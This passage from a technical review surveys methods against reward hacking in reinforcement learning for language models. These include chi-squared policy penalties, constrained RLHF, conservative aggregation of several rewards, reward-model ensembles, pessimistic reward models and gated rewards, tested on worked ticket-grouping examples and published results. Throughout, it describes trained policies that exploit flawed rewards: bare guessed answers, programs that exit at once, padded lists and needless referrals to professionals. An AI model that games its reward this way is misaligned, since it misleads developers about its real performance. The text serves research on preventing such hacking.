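HEPO trains the two policies together. Each collects half of the experience, and both learn from all of it, with a correction for the experience the other policy collected. This avoids training π_H in advance and needs no more data than ordinary PPO.

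Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks for which experts had carefully designed heuristic rewards. A HEPO policy had a 62% chance of beating one trained on the heuristic reward alone. Training on a fixed weighted sum of the task and heuristic rewards did slightly worse than training on the heuristic reward alone. Training on the task reward alone usually did worse still, because success was too rare to learn from. For the same reason, HEPO did worse when its baseline was a policy trained only on the task reward.

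They also asked twelve graduate students to write heuristic rewards for the cabinet task in a short time. With the students' rewards, HEPO averaged 0.94 and ordinary training averaged 0.44, on a scale where 1 is the result with the experts' reward. HEPO did clearly better than ordinary training with nine of the twelve rewards. Two students had reversed the sign of the distance term, so their rewards encouraged the robot to move away from the cabinet.

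All this requires a task reward that a program can measure throughout training. The support desk could use HEPO only on tickets that staff have already sorted, with F1 as the task reward. On those tickets, adding F1 to the composite gives the correct grouping 1.80 and the grouping by shared wording 1.05, so the hack would disappear even without the constraint. The constraint would be weak, because it only requires the policy to do as well as one trained on the composite alone, which could end up at a true quality of 0.17. Requiring the policy to match the reference policy's 0.61 would protect more, and would rule out exactly what Laidlaw and colleagues define as hacking. HEPO also isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy, and it trains two policies at once, which takes a lot of memory for large language models.

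### Limiting what the policy does and where it ends up

The usual KL penalty compares the two policies' choices in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training should instead compare how often the policies reach each situation and take each action there. In their simulated insulin controller, giving slightly less insulin at every step looks like a small change, but the effects accumulate and push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

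They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence (χ²). This is the ratio of an output's frequency under the new policy to its frequency under the reference policy, averaged over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. An output that becomes 50 times as common contributes log 50, or 3.9, to the KL average but 49 to χ². The difference is even larger for rare, extreme outputs. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, where a KL divergence of 0.005 raised the average reward by 10, χ² would be about 25.

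The method rests on a theorem. If the proxy has correlation r with true reward under the reference policy, then

(gain in true reward) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [(gain in proxy) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where both gains are relative to the reference policy and the σ's are standard deviations under it. If training makes the right-hand side positive, true reward must have risen. This suggests subtracting σ_proxy · √(1 − r²) · √χ² from the proxy reward, so that a proxy with a higher correlation needs a weaker penalty.

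For the tickets, r is about 0.81 and σ_proxy about 0.045, so the coefficient on √χ² is about 0.026. Always producing the correct grouping raises the composite by 0.027, which is more than the penalty of 0.022, so the theorem guarantees that true quality rises by at least 0.07. The actual gain is 0.39. Always grouping by shared wording raises the composite by 0.11, but the penalty is 0.19. The policy that maximises the penalised composite produces the correct grouping 84% of the time and has a true quality of 0.88. With an ordinary KL penalty, true quality reaches only about 0.77, even at the best possible β.

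Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. Their results for true reward, where higher is better, were:

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Usual KL penalty | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Insulin control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
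| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The usual penalty prevented disaster in all five settings, but it barely improved on the reference policy in the pandemic simulation and did slightly worse in insulin control. The new penalty improved on the reference policy in all five. For a language model that writes one answer per prompt, however, comparing situations adds nothing, because the policy does not influence which prompts it receives. Only the switch to χ² matters there, and its gain was small compared with the variation between runs. Comparing situations should matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

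The table shows each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers chose by looking at true reward. The formula for the strength also requires an estimate of r, which takes some measurements of true quality. However, the new penalty worked well over a wider range of strengths, so its strength should be easier to set, but in most environments it needs an additional network to estimate how much the two policies differ.

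### Averages and oscillating weights

A constraint on an average can hide serious failures. Safe-RLHF, an earlier method that trains a language model to be helpful while keeping its average learned harm score below a threshold, could meet that threshold by balancing a few harmful answers with many harmless ones. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also object that Lagrangian training guarantees the threshold only on average over training, not for the single model that users get.

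They propose a penalty with a fixed weight,

helpfulness − λ · max(average harm − threshold, 0),

which applies only when the average harm score exceeds the threshold. If helpfulness lies between 0 and R, and λ is at least R/ε, the best policy exceeds the threshold by no more than ε. For example, keeping the excess below 0.01 with R = 1 requires λ = 100. The guarantee assumes that training finds the best policy, and in practice the researchers used a moderate λ. It also still concerns an average over answers. Pandit and colleagues chose not to constrain every answer separately because they expected this to make training brittle.

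Changing the multipliers and the policy together can also make both oscillate. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a simple problem in which one player chooses x to raise x·y and the other chooses y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If each player takes small steps, the pair circles the solution and slowly moves away from it. With a step size of 0.1, it is 64% further away after 100 steps. Something similar can happen with the desk's floor on size. Too many single tickets push the multiplier above 0.67, the policy then shifts to correct groupings, the multiplier falls, and single tickets return.

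Moskovitz and colleagues reduced such swings by keeping each multiplier within fixed bounds and limiting the momentum of its updates. Li, Ju and Shroff instead predict where the policy and multipliers are heading, then use that prediction to correct each update. They prove that the final policy converges to the solution if it can assign any set of probabilities to its outputs. For neural networks, they prove only that it comes within a gap that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

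### Thresholds on flawed signals

Even a constraint that training satisfies perfectly can fail if its signal is inaccurate. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe-RLHF's harm score depended more on words than on meaning. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, a reply recommending a locksmith scored 0.80, well into the unsafe range. A policy trained to stay below the threshold would learn to avoid words that raise the score, and might still give harmful advice in milder language.

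They trace part of the problem to how the score was trained on comparisons. People who compare every pair among k answers to a prompt make k(k − 1)/2 judgements of which answer is more harmful, but give only k labels for whether an answer is harmful at all. With ten answers, that is 45 comparisons and 10 labels. The comparisons can therefore push a harmless answer into the unsafe range just because the others are safer. A classifier trained directly on safe and unsafe labels gave the locksmith reply a score of 0.05.

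Laidlaw and colleagues object more broadly that constrained training just shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights. This seems a little harsh, because a threshold such as "99% of trips without a collision" is easier to discuss than a weight. But the objection applies fully to signals like cohesion, whose right value nobody knows without looking at correct groupings.

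Designers can also correct the reward itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does this for cases where there is no good reference policy to stay close to. People compare the trained policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, which may be mediocre, and a network learns from their choices a correction to add to the original reward. The training objective keeps the correction near zero where the original reward agreed with those choices. Where it disagreed, the objective favours lowering the reward for the rejected behaviour over raising it for the preferred one. The policy then trains on the corrected reward, and the process repeats. On several reward-hacking benchmarks, this method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

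For the support desk, staff would compare ticket groups based on shared wording with groups from the reference policy, and the correction would learn to lower the reward for grouping by wording. Unlike a floor or a cap, these comparisons provide new information during training about which tickets belong together.

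## Does it help to judge an output by its weakest or least certain score?

An alternative to limiting individual scores is to combine them so that a low or uncertain one lowers the total more than it would in an average. This conservative aggregation has two uses, which share formulas but need different justifications.

When several reward models estimate the same quality, disagreement between them is a reason to distrust their average. If three models score an answer's helpfulness at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, at most one of them is right. But if the scores measure different qualities, such as 0.9 for correctness, 0.8 for clarity and 0.2 for brevity, all three may be right, and the low brevity score may be acceptable because a hard question needed a long answer.

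### Why caution works for estimates of one quality

Let q(y) be the true quality of output y, and let m(y) be the lowest score that any of the models gives it. If at least one model does not overestimate y, then m(y) ≤ q(y). Suppose this holds for every output, and let ŷ be the output with the highest m. For any other output y,

q(ŷ) ≥ m(ŷ) ≥ m(y).

So ŷ can be worse than y by at most q(y) − m(y), the amount by which the lowest score underestimates y. The models can be very wrong about bad outputs, as long as at least one model doesn't overrate each bad output by much and some good output gets fairly high scores from all of them.

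This argument fails when the scores measure different things. Grouping by shared wording has a lowest score of 0.80 but a true quality of 0.17, so the lowest score is not a lower bound on quality. The correct grouping has a lowest score of 0.70 and a true quality of 1.00. Its cohesion score of 0.70 is accurate, and its higher size score does not suggest that either score is wrong.

Penalising uncertainty doesn't stop high scores from compensating for low ones either. In the mathematics run of *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, an ensemble of checkers would have agreed that the short answers were wrong, well formatted and short, so there would have been no disagreement to penalise.

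### Four rules

| Rule | Total for one output |
|---|---|
| Minimum | min(r1, …, rk) |
| Variance penalty | mean of the scores − λ · variance of the scores |
| Geometric mean | r1^w1 · r2^w2 · … · rk^wk, with weights that add up to 1 |
| Log-sigmoid sum | log s(r1 − c1) + … + log s(rk − ck) |

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, and ci is a reference value for signal i.

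When the reward is the minimum of several signals, improving any signal but the lowest does not raise it. This can leave a policy with little to learn from. Suppose three signals are each 0 or 1, and each is 1 for 30% of answers, independently of the others. Only 2.7% of answers score 1 on all three, so about 80% of GRPO's groups of eight contain no such answer. Every answer in those groups gets a reward of zero, so the policy learns nothing from them.

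A related problem appears in Li and colleagues' two-signal model. When the reward is the minimum of the two signals, the easy action and the main action both earn η on average, because only answers that satisfy both signals are rewarded. The minimum therefore removes the easy action's advantage without favoring the main action. In the medical experiments described earlier, crediting a group of criteria only when an answer met all of them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.

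With the variance penalty, improving a score can lower the total. Raising signal i by a small amount changes the total in proportion to 1 − 2λ(ri − mean), which is negative once the signal is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. This is reasonable in an ensemble, where an unusually high score is suspect, but when the signals measure different qualities, it penalizes an output for doing especially well on one of them. If λ is above 2.5, the desk could raise the correct grouping's total by slightly lowering its perfect size score.

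The geometric mean depends on proportional changes in each signal. Halving a signal with weight w multiplies the total by 2^(−w), so a loss of 0.1 lowers the total more when the signal starts at 0.2 than when it starts at 0.9. If any signal is zero, the total is zero.

Both the geometric mean and the minimum can select balanced outputs that no weighted sum selects. For the earlier outputs with scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), either rule gives 0, 0 and 0.45, so both select the third. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains a language model to improve molecules, avoids a plain average for this reason. It uses a geometric mean or a smooth minimum, which is close to the lowest score but also depends slightly on the others.

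The log-sigmoid sum loses its learning signal at high scores. Far below the reference value, each extra unit of score adds almost one unit to the total. At the reference value, it adds half a unit, and at three units above, it adds less than 0.05.

### The tickets under each rule

The table uses λ = 1 for the variance penalty and shows the geometric mean with two sets of weights:

| Grouping | Minimum | Variance penalty | Geometric, equal weights | Geometric, 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | True quality |
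|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grouping | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Twelve single tickets | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0 |
| One group of ten and two single tickets | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Groups by shared wording | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.17 |

Taking the minimum rejects the single tickets most clearly. A geometric mean with little weight on size still ranks them above the correct grouping, at 0.83 against 0.73, because a size score of 0.25 with a weight of 0.10 lowers the total by only 13%. If the other two signals share the remaining weight equally, size needs 18% of the weight to reverse the ranking, compared with 25% in a weighted sum, so the geometric mean helps only modestly.

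Every rule scores the groups by shared wording above the correct grouping. Any rule that never lowers the total when a signal rises must do the same. The variance penalty can lower the total, but the correct grouping has both a lower mean and a larger variance here (0.020 against 0.007), so it scores lower at any λ. The log-sigmoid sum also ranks shared wording first. If the desk counts each 0.1 as one unit and uses the correct grouping's scores as reference values, single tickets get −7.68, the correct grouping −2.08 and shared wording −1.21.

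### Good on every property

The log-sigmoid sum comes from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024). Reward models often learn from pairs of answers under the Bradley–Terry model, in which s(r(y) − r(y′)) is the probability that a person prefers y to y′. Wang and colleagues call an answer good on a property if people would prefer it to a reference answer. If judgements of the properties are independent for a given answer, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities, and the log-sigmoid sum is the logarithm of that product.

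In their example, one answer has a 0.9 probability of being good on each of two properties, and another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw scores are log-odds, and they add up to about 4.39 for both answers, but the products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45. With a KL penalty of weight 1, training on the transformed scores raises the odds of the balanced answer over the other by a factor of 1.8, while training on the raw scores leaves those odds unchanged.

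The researchers trained a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw scores by counting how often an answer beat the initial model's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better even close to the initial model, where there was little hacking, so the transformation itself seems to help. Its lead grew further from the initial model, as the raw sum led to hacking. A larger reward model scored the answers, but it had learned from the same preference data as the training rewards and may have shared some of their errors.

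The same transformation also reduced hacking of a single reward. Policies trained on raw scores increasingly answered in lists or told users to consult a professional, and the transformed scores made both less common. When one answer has a 0.999 probability of being good and another has 0.99, training on raw scores multiplies the likelihood of the better answer relative to the other by about 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01.

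Reference values, rather than weights, determine how much training focuses on each signal. If a signal's reference value is low, its transformed score flattens early and training concentrates on the other signals. If the reference value is too high, the transformed score behaves like the raw one. Using zero as the reference value for every prompt did worse than no transformation. Wang and colleagues instead used an estimated percentile of the initial model's scores on each prompt or, for harmlessness, the score of a stock refusal.

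### Ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty as ways to combine several estimates of one quality. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judgement. They trained five proxy models on the same comparisons from 46,000 prompts, varying only the random seed. In some tests they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

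In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles beat single proxies by up to about 30% with clean labels and 70 to 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, using the ensemble's mean score led to over-optimisation, but using its minimum score or penalising variance did not. In PPO training, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single proxy needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced quality.

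Disagreement within the ensemble explains much of the difference. With flipped labels, the variance between the proxies' scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Maximising the mean had led the policy towards answers that some proxies scored too highly.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. They trained T5 language models from scratch with five random seeds and turned each into a reward model. These ensembles were more diverse than ones whose members shared the same pretrained model, as those of Coste and colleagues did. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the selected answer beat the initial model's, according to a larger reward model:

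| Rule | Summaries, smallest reward models | Summaries, largest | Dialogue, largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5 | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Mean | 72.1 | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1 | 89.5 | 79.7 |
| Minimum | 72.7 | 88.3 | 79.2 |

Ensembles helped in every case, but the cautious rules beat averaging the scores only with the smallest reward models. Most of the benefit came from having several diverse models rather than from the rule for combining them.

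Training with reinforcement learning then exposed errors that diversity did not remove. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data were lists, compared with roughly 50% of the policy's answers. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries instead became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues used the mean to illustrate these hacks, but the individual reward models rewarded the same habits. A habit that raises every reward model's score also raises the minimum, so using the minimum would not have detected it.

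The two studies are compatible. Flipped labels are random, so different proxies probably fit them in different ways, whereas a preference for lists or longer text is systematic, and all the proxies can learn it. Under the correlated-error formula given earlier, averaging likewise reduces independent errors but not shared ones. Eisenstein and colleagues add that an ensemble's members can disagree about close calls and still agree on outputs far from their training data, because they extrapolate in the same direction.

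### Newer forms of pessimism

Pessimism here means treating an uncertain reward as if it were low. Using an ensemble for this takes a lot of compute, because every member has to score every answer. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) estimates uncertainty from a single reward model by checking how much an answer's internal representation differs from those in the preference data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a related penalty for answers whose representations are unusual for the initial model.

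Zhang and colleagues also argue that taking the worst case for each answer separately is too pessimistic. Suppose one model scores two answers 1 and 0, another scores them 0 and 1, and the policy produces each answer half the time. The minimum score for each answer is 0, so the average of the minimums is 0, even though both models give the policy an average of 0.5. Their method instead searches for the single reward function that is worst for the policy as a whole, compared with a set of acceptable reference answers.

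Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply pessimism when choosing among finished answers. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The prediction error tends to be large on unusual answers, and they subtract a multiple of it from the reward. With 512 answers per problem, the percentage of correct choices was:

| Choose by | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Mixed reasoning |
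|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus uncertainty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Lowest uncertainty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty clearly helped, but ignoring the reward worked almost as well on school mathematics and better on the other two tests. Much of the gain seems to come from picking typical answers. The reward model was so misleading on unfamiliar problems that using it at all made the results worse.

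Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train the reward model itself to give cautious scores. Their method, PET, repeatedly selects the answers that the current reward model scores highest and lowers their scores relative to reference answers. A second term keeps the model accurate on the human preference data, which prevents it from lowering every score. In a summarisation test, choosing answers with the revised model raised the win rate against human summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Training a policy on the revised model also worked without a KL penalty, although the policy moved far from its starting point.

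*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) modifies GRPO to give an answer less weight in the update when the range of plausible rewards for it is wide. It does not lower the reward itself.

Pessimism can also work without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy straight from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the pairs into separate parts and train one policy on each. Apart from a correction factor, the combined policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it. An answer therefore becomes rare if one policy almost never produces it, even if another produces it half the time.

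In tests, ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got much worse, while the ensemble levelled off. At its best point, the ensemble beat the initial model in 76.1% of comparisons for a Llama model and 87.2% for a Mistral model. The better of two rival methods reached 70.7% and 82.8%. Two or three members were enough, and adding more could make the results worse because each member then had less data. The ensemble takes longer to generate answers, and it is not a single model that a team could train further.

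A proof shows that the method's loss depends on how well the data cover good answers, rather than every possible answer. The proof applies to finite sets of prompts and answers, and assumes that all the preferences reflect one true reward. If one member were trained on judgements of correctness and another on judgements of brevity, the method would still favour answers that have a high probability under both, but the proof would not apply.

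### What caution costs

Too much pessimism makes a policy avoid good outputs just because they are unusual. Dai and colleagues object that ensembles and uncertainty penalties also change the scores of familiar answers, which the reward model can already score accurately.

The minimum also needs scores on a common scale. If the desk recorded size from 0 to 10, the single tickets would have a size score of 2.5 and a minimum of 0.90, while the correct grouping's minimum would stay at 0.70. Reward models that learn from pairs have a subtler version of this problem, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt does not change its predictions. If one ensemble member scores every answer to a prompt five points lower than the others do, it alone determines the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by training each model to keep its scores centred near zero.

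Automatic rescaling can introduce new errors. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking lists of recommendations, rescales each signal so that the lowest value in a group becomes 0 and the highest 1. It then applies a small positive floor, so that one low score cannot reduce the whole reward to zero, and takes a weighted geometric mean. If the desk scored its four groupings this way, with equal weights and a floor of 0.01, the correct grouping would score 0.05 and the single tickets 0.22, because the correct grouping has the lowest cohesion and alignment of the four.

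Taking the minimum can also let one broken score control the whole reward. If a bug made alignment return 0.10 for every grouping, the minimum would be 0.10 for all four, and the policy would stop learning. Under a weighted sum, alignment would add the same amount to every total, and GRPO would still learn from cohesion and size. If the bug instead returned random values between 0 and 0.2, the minimum would be entirely noise.

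The desk can avoid some of these problems by being cautious only where several scores estimate the same thing. For example, three judge models could score how well each heading fits, and the desk could use the lowest of their scores for alignment, then combine it with cohesion and size using whatever weights it thinks fair. A single judge that scores too high could no longer raise the reward, but the groups based on shared wording would still score highest unless at least one judge marked them down for containing tickets about different problems.

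## Does it help to credit secondary signals only when the main one is met?

With a gate, designers choose one main signal and credit the others only on outputs that satisfy it. Li and colleagues propose this rule for a main and a secondary signal that are each 0 or 1:

reward = main × (1 + λ · secondary) / (1 + λ)

The positive number λ sets how much the secondary signal counts. If the main signal is correctness and the secondary one is brevity, the four cases are:

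| Answer | Reward | Reward with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 1/(1 + λ) | 0.5 |
| Correct and short | 1 | 1 |

Crediting brevity only when the answer is correct means that a wrong answer earns nothing extra for being short. The rule also avoids GRPO's problem with small weights. When every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are 0, so there are no differences to magnify when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

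In the two-signal model, training on a sum always ends with the easy action. Li and colleagues prove that with the gate, training ends with the main action from any starting policy and for any positive λ, provided ρ is above 0 and η is below 1. The main action's expected reward is higher than the easy action's by (1 − η)ρ/(1 + λ), and an answer that satisfies only the secondary signal gets the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the expected reward is 0.505 for the main action and 0.10 for the easy action. The proof has the same restrictions as the one for sums, and convergence can be just as slow. With ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.95, one calculation took 1.2 million updates.

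Some gates cover only part of the reward. *StructReward* (2026), a method for models that reason about images, uses

0.10 · format + 0.25 · correct + 0.75 · correct · process · (1 + 0.15 · consistency),

where process measures how well the reasoning steps match a reference. Matching steps earn nothing if the final answer is wrong. Format stays outside the gate, however, so in a group of wrong answers GRPO would rank them by format alone.

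### Choosing the main signal

Designers often know which signal matters most. When they don't, Li and colleagues train the starting policy on each signal alone for 300 steps and choose the signal that changes it least as the main one. They reason that an exploitable signal tends to pull the policy towards outputs it almost never produced before, such as a bare guess instead of a worked solution.

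They measure the movement by KL divergence per token, computed on the trained policy's answers. Suppose training raises the share of answers that use a trick from one in a million to 5%. The divergence computed on the trained policy's answers is about 0.49, and it would be larger if the trick had been rarer before training. If it were computed on the old policy's answers instead, it would be about 0.05 however rare the trick was, because those answers almost never contain it.

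The direction of the divergence affected which signal the test would pick as the main one. On Qwen3-4B, the recommended direction gave 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness, so the test chose correctness. The other direction gave 0.15 and 0.68, which would have made brevity the main signal. With the recommended direction, the test chose correctness in all eight settings, and the secondary signal moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did. Small differences in divergence would mean little, though, because two correctness runs with Qwen3-4B, each for a different test, gave 0.52 and 1.01.

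### Brevity, negative answers and fast programs

The main experiments trained two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems. One secondary signal rewarded answers shorter than 200 tokens. The other rewarded a negative final answer, imitating a flaw in a checker, although only about 5% of the problems have one. The table shows the share of held-out problems that each model solved within four tries:

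| Reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative, 1.7B | Negative, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Plain sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Gate (λ = 1) | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

In the brevity test, the 4B model ended up writing answers of about nine tokens under every rule except the gate. These answers were just a template with a guessed number. With the gate, its answers averaged 175 tokens, compared with 310 after training on correctness alone. The share of answers that were both correct and short rose from 11.8% to 33.2%.

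The minimum credits only answers that are correct and short, so it might seem safe. But a bare guess is always short and sometimes right, about 20% of the time here. The expected rewards of three of the trained 4B policies show why this matters:

| Policy | Under the minimum | Under the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Bare guesses | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Trained on correctness alone | 0.118 | 0.311 |
| Trained with the gate | 0.332 | 0.385 |

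Under the minimum, guessing earns more reward than long, careful solutions because those rarely meet the length limit. The gate gives those solutions half credit, which is enough for them to outscore guessing. The gate-trained policy would also have outscored guessing under the minimum, but training with the minimum converged on guessing and never reached that policy.

The Lagrangian run shows how hard it is for a policy to stop using a shortcut it has learned. The constraint required half of the answers to be short. Once more than half were, the multiplier fell to zero within about 20 steps and training continued on correctness alone, yet the policy kept guessing. Li and colleagues did not test a constraint requiring a minimum level of correctness, which would be closer to what most designers want.

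The gate also had drawbacks. The 4B model's accuracy on a single try was 43.8%, compared with 50.3% after training on correctness alone, a larger drop than the four-try figures show. The share of answers that were short and wrong also rose from 8% to 37%, although the gate gives such answers no credit. Presumably the policy cannot predict which answers will be correct, so it learns to shorten all of them. The value of λ had little effect. As λ rose from 0.25 to 4, the 1.7B model's accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, compared with 31.0% after training on correctness alone.

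In the negative-answer test, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked almost perfectly for the 4B model. The 1.7B model eventually gave negative answers nearly 100% of the time at every secondary weight from 0.1 to 0.5. The 4B model learned to solve more problems, so perhaps fewer of its groups lacked a correct answer. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 failed for the 4B model in the brevity test, so a weight that is safe for one signal may not be safe for another.

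The programming experiments used unit tests as the main signal and running time as the secondary one. With a bonus for programs that finished within 60 milliseconds, training on a plain sum lowered the share of problems the 4B model solved within four tries from 45.9% to 35.0%. With the gate, the model solved 59.5%, about the same as with unit tests alone, and its programs ran about 11% faster on average. A second version set the limit at 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could meet. Training on the sum then taught the model to write programs that exit immediately, and it solved 10.8% of problems, compared with 58.5% with the gate. The held-out set had only 185 problems, but these differences are too large to be due to chance.

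Results with other models were similar for the negative-answer signal and weaker for the brevity signal. Two Llama models trained with the gate and the negative-answer signal solved as many problems as with correctness alone, while training on a sum reduced the share of problems solved from over 90% to about 8%. With the brevity signal, however, the gate cut their single-try accuracy from 76.6% to 65.7% and 62.7%. The Lagrangian rule, which had collapsed on Qwen, kept both Llama models above 60%, so the gate's advantage over it was small.

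### When every answer passes

An earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues used a gate that paid the length reward only for correct answers. Added to the correctness reward, this gives totals of 0, 0, 1 and 2 in the four cases, which GRPO treats exactly like the rule above with λ = 1. For a 7-billion-parameter model on the AIME problems, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the length limit |
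|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ungated | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, ungated | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GRPO, gating raised accuracy on AIME but not on the four other test sets. With GDPO, which standardises each signal separately, gating raised accuracy on three of the five. The gate also made the weights more useful, because lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers. Without the gate, lowering that weight had little effect until it was very small.

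Once every answer in a group passes the gate, only the secondary signal can rank them, and standardisation magnifies even tiny differences. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with GDPO. If one of eight correct answers scores 0.01 lower than the rest on length, its combined score before the batch step is −2.47. In a group with four short correct answers and four wrong ones, each wrong answer gets only −1.87. GDPO therefore penalises a slightly long correct answer in the first group more than a wrong answer in the second.

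They trained three models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing, with gated rewards for length and, in writing, a reward model's score. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average benchmark scores were:

| Gated secondary signals | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 41.3 | 62.3 |
| Removed | 49.2 | 57.0 |
| Adjusted by CONCUR | 48.8 | 68.6 |

Removing the secondary signals raised the mathematics score by more than seven points and lowered the writing score by more than four on all three models, so neither keeping nor removing them suited both tasks. CONCUR keeps the signals but replaces their standardised scores with the closest ones that satisfy two conditions. An answer with a higher main score can never get a lower secondary score, and all answers with a perfect main score get the same secondary score. The first condition matters for writing, where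 the main signal is graded and a short answer that barely passes could otherwise outrank a much better one.

The second condition removes any preference among correct mathematics answers, including the preference for short ones. CONCUR therefore suits designers who care little about length once an answer is correct. *CRoS* (2026) instead ranks correct answers by how much their written reasoning contributes to the final answer, and gives wrong answers no such credit. Leng and colleagues tested another method that compares only correct answers, using their own length reward. It had the lowest mathematics score of the seven rival methods on every model.

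### A gate that opens gradually

After the ungated reward for his search agent failed, Verma replaced it with

F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (grounding − penalties),

where σ is the sigmoid function, the penalties are the three described earlier, and F1 is the agent's correctness signal (word overlap with the reference answer). The factor F1 · σ(F1) is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.05 at an F1 of 0.1, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 1.

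A hard gate, open only for fully correct answers, would give a nearly correct answer based on retrieved passages the same reward as a nearly correct guess. The smooth gate gives the answer based on passages slightly more. Verma also argues that a smooth reward makes training more stable because it is differentiable, but GRPO never differentiates the reward, so the benefit must come from the partial credit. The gate also applies to the penalties, so an agent whose answer is completely wrong isn't penalized even if it searched a dozen times.

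Like taking the minimum of the scores, a hard gate can leave a policy with little to learn from when correct answers are rare, because every answer in a group with no correct one earns 0. Training on correctness alone has the same problem. An ungated sum would keep the policy learning, though mostly about the secondary signals. Verma suggests training on example answers first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems.

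He also changed one part of the design at a time. With F1 as the only reward, the agent collapsed into excessive searching, and he stopped the run at about step 600. With the ungated sum, the agent did not collapse this time but did worse than with the gated reward. A gate with a fixed weight did worst of all. He concludes that the gate improves what the agent learns but isn't necessary for it to keep learning. Tests that remove one secondary signal at a time are unfinished, so it is unclear which signals help.

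### Criteria that must hold together

A rubric with 30 criteria may have no single main signal. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes *ProRubric*, which instead makes the credit for each criterion depend on related ones. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups. For an urgent medical question, the groups might cover ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer receives the sum of a group's weights only if it meets every criterion in that group.

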